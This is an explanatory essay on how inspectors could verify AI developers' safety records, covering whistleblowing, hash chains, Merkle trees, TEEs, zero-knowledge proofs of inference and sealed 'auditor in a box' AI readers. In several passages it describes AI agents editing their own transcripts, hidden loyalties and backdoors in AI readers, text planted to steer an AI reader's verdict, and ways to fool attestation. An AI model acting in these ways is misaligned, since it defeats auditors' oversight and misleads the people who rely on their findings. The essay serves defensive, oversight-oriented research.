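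Insiders can also come forward on their own. At BNFL, one worker admitted the falsification two weeks after the quality control team spotted it, and another said he had known about it. BNFL told the inspectorate on 10 September, the day The Independent informed the company that it planned to publish the story. Staff at the plant had known for three weeks by then, so an inspector who could hear from them directly might have learned much sooner. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

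An anonymous tip still needs checking. In the Delve dispute, DeepDelver's posts relied on leaked documents, and Delve responded that the evidence came from criminal activity and that the posts had taken data out of context. An inspector can use a tip to decide where to look, then request the original records from the developer. An AI reader is well suited to searching those records because the tip gives it a specific event to look for.

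Surprise checks make it harder to prepare a file in advance. If an inspector picks 5% of all safety checks at random and compares each with an independent source, somebody who skips one check has a 5% chance of being caught, but somebody who skips 50 has about a 92% chance, since 0.95^50 is about 8%. Random checks are therefore best at exposing repeated misconduct, such as the false rounds at Oyster Creek. Unannounced visits interrupt work, and the developer will want to escort visitors to protect commercial secrets, which gives staff some warning.

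Punishment can also affect whether false records come to light. The NRC imposed no civil penalties for the false rounds because the plants had found the violations themselves or through checks prompted by its warning, then fixed the weaknesses and disciplined the people responsible. Sparing companies on these grounds gives them a reason to look for false records, but employees have little reason to confess, since the discipline ranged from unpaid leave to dismissal.

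All these remedies reduce staff privacy. Door records show when people arrive, leave and take breaks, and personal phones hold messages to doctors and relatives as well as occasional remarks about work. Using an AI reader to search every employee's phone would probably catch some hidden discussions, but the gain would be small relative to the intrusion. A more proportionate rule would ban making safety decisions on private apps, require staff to forward any work message that ends up there, and allow a search only when other evidence points to a particular person and period. Employees who want to hide something could still talk in person, and an inspector would learn about it only if one of them told her.

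## Can records be made hard to forge or alter?

Cryptography can stop a developer from changing an old record without anyone noticing, and newer methods can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer. In the Heron example, these tools would have exposed the backdated approval, but not the invented meeting or the argument on private phones. All of these tools use hashes, which are short fingerprints that can show whether two files are identical.

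### Hashes, chains and trees

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit number called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash. An inspector who holds only the hash can therefore check later whether a file is the original. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes this kind of tool, a cryptographic commitment, as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of it.

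A hash can reveal the contents of a short, predictable record. If a ticket can contain only "approved" or "rejected", anyone with the ticket's hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the ticket before hashing it.

A hash chain links records in a fixed order. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone later changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, they would have to update the hash stored in entry 3, which changes entry 3's own hash, and then do the same for every later entry. A developer that controls the whole log could do this in seconds, so the chain protects the records only if an outsider already has a copy of the latest hash.

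A Merkle tree makes single entries much quicker to check. Suppose the Heron log has four entries: the retest report, the approval, the chemistry training job and the release. The log software hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h12 = hash(h1, h2)

h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)

The inspector needs to keep only the root. To prove that the approval is in the log, the developer gives her the approval, h1 and h34. She hashes the approval to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result equals the root she kept, the approval was in the log when somebody computed that root. She can check this without seeing the other three entries.

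The proof needed two extra hashes because a tree of four entries has two rounds of pairing. Doubling the number of entries adds one round, and so one hash. Twenty doublings turn one entry into 1,048,576, so proving that an entry is in a million-entry log takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The tree can also show that nobody has rewritten the older entries. When the log held only the retest report and the approval, its root was h12. An inspector who saved that root can later ask for h34, combine the two and compare the result with the new root. Larger logs need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

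### Fixing the date

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, published by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta in 1991, describes ways to prove when a document existed without showing it to anyone. A service could sign a hash of each customer's document along with the time, but a dishonest customer might persuade the service to sign a false time. To prevent this, one of the schemes includes in each timestamp information from the one before it, so a false date would have to fit between timestamps that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the New York Times, so replacing it would have required collecting every copy of the newspaper.

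An AI developer could similarly put each day's tickets, messages and test results into a Merkle tree at midnight and send the root to a regulator or a public website. The root would cover thousands of records without revealing any of them. If Heron's chair approved the release on 24 March but dated her approval 18 March, she couldn't show that it was among the records covered by the 18 March root.

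A published root shows only that a record existed by a certain time. The record could have been written a week earlier, unless it contains something nobody could have predicted, such as the previous day's root. A nightly root also can't show whether an approval at 16:20 came before a release at 18:00 the same day, so a developer that releases models quickly would need to publish one every hour or even every minute.

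A transparency log is a public Merkle tree whose entries can be added to but not changed or removed. The best-known ones hold website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency. Chrome now rejects new certificates unless there is evidence that public logs have accepted them, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

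The browser's rejection of unlogged certificates matters as much as the log, because it makes those certificates nearly useless. An AI developer could likewise set its servers to reject any model weights without a logged test and approval. Outsiders would still have to compare the roots they receive, because whoever runs the log could show the inspector one version and everyone else another.

### Linking the tested checkpoint to the release

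Software companies have a related problem, because a customer who downloads a program can't easily tell whether it came from the code that engineers reviewed. Digital signatures are part of the solution. The signer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

Three existing tools build on signatures. With in-toto, a project's owner lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. SLSA defines levels of trust for such records. At its first build level a record exists, at the second a hosted build service signs it, and at the third the service keeps its signing key out of reach of the engineers' build scripts. Sigstore gives people short-lived keys tied to an account, such as a work email address, and enters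 their signatures in a public transparency log. It also has a tool for signing model files.

The signed records for Heron could look like this:

| Step | Files in | Files out | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | Checkpoint B | Test report on B | Test server |
| Approval | Test report on B | Approval naming B's hash | Committee chair |
| Chemistry training | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C | Training server |
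| Release | Approval naming B's hash, checkpoint C | None, because the hashes don't match | Release server |

The release software would reject C, and the third row would show the inspector where C came from. If engineers had only compressed B to make it cheaper to run, a signed record of the compression would link the two hashes. The developer's rules could then allow a release after compression but not after further training.

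An engineer might still copy C to the customer-facing servers by hand, so those servers have to check the hash too. The chair's signature shows only that someone used her key to approve B, so she may not have read the report.

### Running the test in a sealed processor

The test server in the table belongs to the developer, and an engineer who controls it could make it sign results from a different model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should prevent this. It is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. When it starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a built-in key that nobody should be able to extract. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the program she expected. This procedure is called remote attestation.

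In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run tests for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer sends encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and this statement is added to a transparency log. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested one.

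The prototype ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four ordinary cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

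If each of Heron's 4,000 red-team conversations had 1,000 tokens, the TEE would take 25 days and cost $232, compared with under six hours and about $5 on the GPU. The TEE itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues think a GPU with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about five times.

The prototype also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A TEE can do the compression itself and attest that the small model came from the large one, but an inspector would still need evidence that the two respond similarly to dangerous requests.

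### Proving the answer mathematically

A developer can use zero-knowledge proofs without a special chip. It first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the model with that fingerprint produces that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to evaluation results. The method worked on several kinds of small model but was extremely slow for language models. One proof for a model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, and each generated token needed its own proof.

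Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that can prove a whole reply, including the model's random choices between possible words.

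| Model and system | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 3 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | 0.2 MB | 2 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

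The rows aren't directly comparable because the hardware differs, and so do the claims being proved. FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single GPU. FlashProve needs about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same prompts, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answers normally.

That is too expensive for every customer's request, but perhaps not for an audit. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 4,000 conversations of that length would cost about $256 and keep one GPU busy for a little over four days. South and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the cost. The developer could run the test normally, and the inspector could then pick a few answers and demand proofs only for those.

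The bigger obstacle is that these systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one customers use. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. FlashProve and Sable use versions of the models rewritten in whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary version of Maverick matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A check that required an exact match would therefore have rejected genuine replies. The developer would have to run the whole-number version for customers too, or the inspector would have to accept a looser check.

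FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, which is much shorter than most real conversations, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) points out. By default, it checks only one token of the answer. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

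*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random pieces of the normal floating-point calculation instead. The model then doesn't need to be rewritten, but under the default settings a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. A stricter threshold requires more samples and makes the proof take longer.

In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test inputs. This order prevents the developer from training a special model on those inputs and substituting it for the original. Proving the parts of the calculation that the method covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

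A valid proof doesn't show when the test took place. A developer that skipped its red-teaming in March could run the tests in May and still produce a valid proof for every answer. It could also run 20 versions of a test and show the inspector only the one with the best result. Nor does a proof make a weak test informative, and South and colleagues acknowledge that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

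### Anthropic's signed tokens

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it now signs all of its internal token traffic (the pieces of text that its models process), which is less demanding than a mathematical proof. A system that receives signed text can detect whether it was changed after signing. This could help catch AI agents that edit their own transcripts, provided that the text is signed before it reaches anything the agents control.

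The signatures have already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is some evidence that the check works on a real fault, but little evidence that it would work against a deliberate attack, in which someone might take over the signing system.

Anthropic also built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether outputs came from a specified set of weights. The company used to call this project "provable inference" and now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks several methods could give enough confidence. It hasn't published how the prototype works, what it costs or how often it would miss a substituted model. FlashProve is a separate research project. According to Ticong, Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

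The signed traffic would be most useful to an inspector if she received a root hash of it at regular intervals from the start. Anthropic controls the keys, so if it handed over the signed text only during an audit, she would have to trust that nobody had signed a new version the week before.

### Sealed lies and missing entries

The methods support different audit claims:

| Method | Occurrence | Timing | Completeness |
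|---|---|---|---|
| Log with published roots | No support | A record existed by a certain time | Exposes later deletions, but not events that nobody logged |
| Signed build records | Shows which account or machine vouched for a step | Shows the order of linked steps | Exposes a missing required step |
| Test in a TEE | Shows that the test ran, if the hardware is sound | Needs a timestamp | No support |
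| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that the model produces the answer | Needs a timestamp | No support |
| Signed tokens | Shows that the text is unchanged since signing | Needs a timestamp | Needs numbered messages to expose gaps |

The first row shows why a sealed log can't catch every forgery. If an assistant wrote minutes for a committee meeting that never happened and logged them at 17:00 on 18 March, the hash, timestamp and signature would all be valid. The technicians at the Vogtle nuclear plant could have sealed their made-up calibration data in the same way.

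Sealing does make such a lie harder to maintain. The assistant has to choose the details that day, before she knows what is in the door records or what the inspector will compare. She also can't test the minutes on an AI reader two months later and correct whatever it flags. If one of the supposed attendees turns out to have been on a plane, she can no longer change the minutes.

Work that never enters the log is a harder problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a computing cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what it was used for, but places undeclared computers outside its scope. A secret cluster or a conversation on a private phone would leave no gap in a Merkle tree. If the test software on declared systems logs the start of every test, a failed test that someone omits from the report will still have a log entry.

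A hash also doesn't preserve the record itself. If the developer deletes the retest report, h1 remains in the tree, so the inspector can tell that a file is missing, but she can't recover its contents.

Whether a signature can be trusted depends on who controls the key. Anyone who stole the chair's key could approve a release in her name. The company probably issues her key, so her signature offers little protection if senior managers are behind the fraud.

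TEEs have a similar weakness if the developer owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has in its own data centre. With the right key, the developer could sign a false statement that an approved test had run.

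Running the test on someone else's hardware makes this harder. Amazon owned the machines in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so an inspector of Anthropic might not want to rely on its machines alone. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But one broken TEE would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions. The choice of chips is also limited, because this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips, as Song notes.

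Harack thinks that today's protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He proposes that the developer's computers produce cryptographic commitments while they work. The developer would later take the underlying data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. There, the inspector's software would compare the data with the commitments, then check whether the work had followed the rules.

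## Could rival companies or states trust an AI to read secret records?

An AI reader would see some of a developer's most sensitive files, including unreleased research, known security weaknesses and private messages. The developer might fear that the AI would leak these to the inspector, who could be a rival company or a foreign government. The inspector might fear that the AI would favour the developer, because the developer had chosen it, tampered with it or put misleading text in the records. Running the AI on sealed hardware helps a lot with leaks but much less with favouritism.

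### Confining and erasing the reader

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an operator can verifiably wipe the memory of a computer that has read secret files, but not the memory of a human inspector. They consider banning human assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years after an inspection. In the most extreme version, which they think is unworkable in most cases, assessors would live for years in places with no outside connection. An AI reader could instead run on an isolated machine and send out only one agreed answer before the operators wipe the machine's memory.

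In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues argue that a model confined in this way could replace the neutral person whom two distrustful parties would otherwise need. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt and an answer format. The model reads the company's code and database and can output only "YES" or "NO".

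A 2025 paper sets three conditions for trusting an AI model with secret records. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must flow only along paths that both sides can check, and the model must be honest and good enough at the task. The paper describes each condition as only partly achievable at the time. It also acknowledges that this approach gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, whose guarantees rest on mathematical assumptions. But cryptography needs a precisely defined calculation, and nobody knows how to turn "did the committee seriously discuss the risks?" into one.

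A language model may be the wrong tool for precise questions. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a thousand puzzles about colouring the points of a network, and it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. It did better when it wrote a program to check them. That model is old now, but an audit should still use ordinary code to compare hashes and dates, and use a language model only for reading meeting minutes and messages.

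### The auditor in a box

A 2026 prototype called an "auditor in a box" turns this idea into working software. It puts an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). An audit would work like this:

1. The developer and the inspector write a plan that lists the records to be read, the steps to run and the answers that may come out. Each step is either ordinary code or a prompt to a named model. Both sides sign the plan.
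2. The box creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them, which the developer uses to encrypt its records. Only the same approved program on the same chip can decrypt them.
3. The inspector sends a question. The box rejects it if it falls outside the plan.
4. The model reads the records and reaches a verdict. A simple program then controls what leaves the box, and it can restrict the output to one "yes" or "no" even if the model misbehaves.
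5. If the verdict goes against the developer, it can appeal.

The encrypted storage was designed to let an AI company monitor customers' conversations for misuse without being able to read them freely. It would be less useful in a safety audit, because the developer could falsify its own tickets and messages before encrypting them, and would still have to regularly hand over hashes of these records to rule out later changes.

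The developer can appeal by correcting the data that caused the mistake and running the check again, or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear the developer, for example by showing that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. The box evaluates the appeal without revealing the records. A public ledger lists accepted and rejected appeals, so repeated attempts to find a version that passes would be visible.

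The designers seem too optimistic that this could settle almost any dispute. They expect a wrongly accused party to have evidence to clear itself, but a developer might have held a proper review and kept poor notes. Letting the developer correct data is also risky when the data are the evidence, so a safety audit should preserve the original record and allow only additions. Nobody will appeal if the reader wrongly reports that the developer complied.

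### Was every release reviewed before launch?

Suppose an inspector puts this question to a developer that made 20 releases in a year, including the invented model Heron. Under the plan, ordinary code would take the hash and launch time of each release from the customer-facing servers and look for an earlier approval of the same hash. The language model would then read the committee's papers to check that the checkpoint had been reviewed.

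The committee reviewed Heron's checkpoint B, but the developer released checkpoint C, so the answer would be "no". The developer might appeal, arguing that C was only a minor change. If the plan allowed exemptions signed by the head of safety, the box could search for one, find none and reject the appeal.

With a yes-or-no answer, the inspector would learn that at least one of the 20 releases had failed, but not which one. A slightly longer answer would be much more useful. The table shows the most information each answer could reveal, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

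| Answer | Most it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether all 20 releases passed | 1 bit |
| How many failed | About 4.4 bits |
| Which ones failed | 20 bits |
| A 500-word report | About 24,000 bits |

Naming the failed releases would reveal very little about how the models work, so a strict one-bit limit seems unnecessary. The AI also needs to be able to answer "can't tell" when the records are unclear, because otherwise it has to guess.

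A "yes" would cover only the releases on the list. If the developer left out a server that its own staff used, the box could still correctly report that every listed release had passed. The designers recognise this problem and distinguish proof that a declared activity happened from proof that nothing else was going on. By default, the box provides only the first.

They are also frank about how unfinished the prototype is:

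- Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data.
- The system doesn't save plans and data, which may disappear when the TEE restarts.
- Two people would find the interface hard to pick up and use.
- The tools for negotiating a plan explore only part of that problem.
- Nobody with a real interest in breaking the security has tried to do so.

Their worked example is also much easier than a safety audit. In it, a company asks what percentage of a user's chats are about work, and the box returns only the totals. The example shows that the steps fit together, but not that the model could judge a disputed safety review.

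### What a narrow question misses

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a similar design on more difficult material. The inspector's AI breaks a broad question into narrow ones. A second AI reads the private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits, enough for ten characters of ordinary text.

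For the files, Rowstron used the code behind 21 published research papers and treated that code as private. When the inspector's AI had the wrong paper, the system correctly reported a mismatch all 21 times. With the right papers, it reported a full match for 18, and the three exceptions looked correct to a human reader.

It was less reliable on matters of judgement. Three further questions were about the code alone, such as whether it seemed complete and tested. Swapping the papers shouldn't have changed those answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. An inspector who received a one-word answer about a borderline safety review couldn't tell that a second run might give the opposite answer.

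Rowstron then gave a coding tool full access to the files, and it disagreed with 11 of the 105 verdicts. In one case it found source files with no working code, although the narrow reader had called the program complete and tested. The narrow reader had found that this program didn't match its paper, but it carried nothing over from one question to the next. The tool's agreement with the other 94 verdicts is only modest support for them, since the tool used the same Gemini model and could see the earlier verdicts.

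Limiting the answers an AI reader can give protects the developer's secrets, but it also prevents the AI from reporting discoveries it wasn't asked about. METR's investigators at OpenAI were free to compare the transcripts they had with the message board, which is how they found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. An AI restricted to agreed questions could have answered all of them about the transcripts it had without ever mentioning that others were missing.

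Counting bits is also a poor measure of harm. The answer to "Did your latest training run fail?" is only one bit, but a rival might value it highly. The developer therefore has good reason to approve the questions as well as limit their number, and Rowstron suggests this as an extension. However, a developer that sees each question in advance learns what the inspector suspects.

### Sending people back in

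Under the auditor in a box proposal, human evaluators would visit periodically to deal with this. An evaluator from an organisation such as METR would get broad access to a developer, work out which questions matter and turn some of them into automatic checks. Each check might send out one bit a week. The evaluator would return regularly to make sure the checks were still connected to the systems in real use, and to look for new questions.

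This division of labour seems sensible, because people are better at noticing that a question is missing, and a machine can repeat the same check every week without carrying secrets off the site. But the human visitor still sees the secrets, so the proposal reduces the developer's exposure without removing it.

The designers claim that the visits would also show that nothing was happening outside the checks, because the evaluator would have had access to the whole system. No current embedded assessment offers that much access, and a few people could not examine a whole company even if it did. Someone could also disconnect a check between visits. If visits were six months apart and this happened at a random time, the check would stay disconnected for three months on average. Surprise visits would help, as would letting the evaluator search sealed records from the whole period since the last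 visit.

### Who supplies the model?

Rival companies could easily disagree about which model should read the records. The prototype's example plan uses Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and one of Google's competitors might object to that. Rowstron's test only emulated the sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It sent files to an outside company's model because the strongest models were not available inside a TEE. In a real audit, OpenAI would be very unlikely to agree to send its private messages to a competitor such as Google.

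With open weights, both sides can test the model and use its hash to confirm that the box is running the same one. But open weights don't reveal whether the model has a hidden loyalty, meaning a trained tendency to favour one party in certain situations while behaving normally in others. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for known backdoors.

An experiment published in March 2025 provides some evidence that such checks can work. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. But the teams knew they were looking for something worrying, and companies that release open weights often keep the training data private.

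Each side could instead supply its own AI reader and run both in the same box. If the two disagreed, a human would look at the records. Each side could also test the readers on planted violations that the other side hadn't seen. This wouldn't rule out a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, but it would make ordinary bias easier to detect.

### Text that could steer the reader

A developer writes the records that the AI will judge, so it could include text intended to influence the verdict. The risk is greater if the model's weights are open, because the developer can test such text on an identical copy. Keeping the model secret would make this testing harder, but then the developer couldn't check what was reading its files.

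The auditor in a box has two proposed defences against manipulation. The plan can allow several models and choose one at random for each run. Each side can also add its own secret filter to detect manipulation, provided that the filter can only read the data and can send out very little. Text that misled one model out of three would still succeed in a third of the runs, although the designers say it would have to work on every candidate model. Running all three models and investigating any disagreement would be safer, but would cost about three times as much.

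Rowstron doesn't expect to prevent this kind of manipulation and relies on deterrence instead. The system hashes every file before the first question, so the developer can't change the records in response to what the reader asks. The developer also signs the record of what the reader saw. Any misleading text therefore remains as evidence. The inspector can also ask whether the files contain instructions aimed at the reader.

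The deterrent works only if somebody eventually checks the detailed log of the reader's reasoning. Only the developer can decrypt that log, so the inspector would need a contract or a court order to see it. Neither project has published a measurement of how often its defences fail. The safest approach for now is to use ordinary code, not the language model, for any question that code can answer, because text in a ticket can't change the result when a program compares two hashes.

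### When a government helps with the forgery

If a company fakes a safety review, records held by its landlord, cloud provider and contractors could expose it. A government could order all of them to change their files. The landlord's door records, which were strong evidence of a committee meeting in the earlier example, would then provide no evidence, because they would be about as likely to show a meeting that never happened as a real one.

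Witnesses are also less independent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They suggest guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and holding interviews on neutral ground. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about high-stakes agreements, because a government could employ only people it trusts and keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the inspectors. A government that planned to cheat would have time to prepare for interviews.

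### Nuclear records and physical measurements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to check records that a government might have falsified. A nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material, much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. Inspectors compare the accounts with the government's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material themselves. The basic calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

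Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors measure 104.8 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.2 kg. False paperwork can change the first three numbers but not the amount the inspectors measure.

Measurements can help inspectors check a state's declaration, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples contained americium, which builds up as plutonium decays and so indicates when it was last purified. The samples pointed to three separate operations. They couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and the country refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites.

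Nuclear inspectors can check records by weighing plutonium, but AI has few equivalent checks. Harack and colleagues note that electricity use can help to reveal an undeclared data centre, but even detailed power data can't reliably show what the computers are doing. The closest equivalent is probably re-running a safety test on a saved checkpoint, though there is no similar way to check the record of a committee meeting.

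### The suppliers' records on Iraq

Records can still expose a government if it doesn't control all of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had done only a little biological research for military purposes. The inspectors obtained records from foreign suppliers showing that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraq said the imports were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year.

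The inspectors couldn't account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq claimed that it had sent the material to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons until after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in August.

An AI that read only Iraq's files might have found a consistent story about hospitals. Foreign sellers' invoices were stronger evidence because Iraq couldn't rewrite them. For an AI agreement, the nearest match would be sales records from foreign chip makers, which could expose a large undeclared data centre but wouldn't show whether a safety committee met.

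Missing records can also have innocent explanations. In 2003, some of Iraq's biological material was still unaccounted for, which helped sustain the belief that Iraq had kept weapons. American-led investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, and some of the paperwork may never have existed. An AI that treated every missing record as evidence of cheating would repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

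### Who inspects whom

Governments that make bilateral agreements have nearly always preferred to inspect each other directly. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used data from Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the states inspected each other without an international body. The same was true of 53% of the mechanisms in agreements among more than two parties. The rest used a body created by the treaty or an existing outside one.

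The figures show only what governments agreed to and not whether it worked, but they suggest that the United States and China would each want their own inspectors, and probably their own AI readers, instead of relying on one neutral machine. Long-term inspection has a precedent. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

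International bodies accounted for only 21% of the mechanisms in the data but carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which check suspected violations. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

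They also describe a staffing problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI reader could reduce the number of specialists needed for routine checks, but an inspectorate with few specialists would be less able to notice when the AI was wrong or someone had tampered with it.

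### Would full access make checking easy?

A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes putting inspectors inside the companies instead of waiting for better technology. Inspectors could question staff, follow the largest computing jobs and compare the declared chips with the manufacturers' sales records. The commentary compares hiding a training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. It also claims that developers would lose little by opening their files, because rival states already get their secrets through staff turnover, hacking and spying.

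Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. The argument is strongest for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many people. It is weaker for safety procedures. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could show inspectors one information system while keeping a second one secret. Keeping a second set of committee messages takes only a few phones, so counting chips wouldn't expose it.

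The claim about secrets is also overstated, because an inspector with read-only access to everything can search at leisure and ask the staff to explain, whereas a spy who steals some research files has to find them and may misunderstand them. Such access would also show a foreign government how the company protects its weights. The risk is greater where a company does military work, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from military sites, as do Harack and colleagues.

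An agreement could combine the two approaches. Inspectors would work inside the companies, and the most sensitive files would go to a neutral data centre that both governments guard and monitor. Each side could encrypt the files with its own key, so that neither could open them alone. AI readers would search the files there first. If the AI readers disagreed or flagged a problem, Harack and colleagues would allow a human assessor to examine agreed parts of the evidence and send out a single bit, "compliant" or "not compliant".

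Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that AI review of secret data would take one to four years to develop, and they rated its feasibility as medium. They warned that models would have to become harder to manipulate, and that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy. Two years later, the prototypes can run an agreed check from start to finish, but nobody has published a test of one against a government trying to defeat it.
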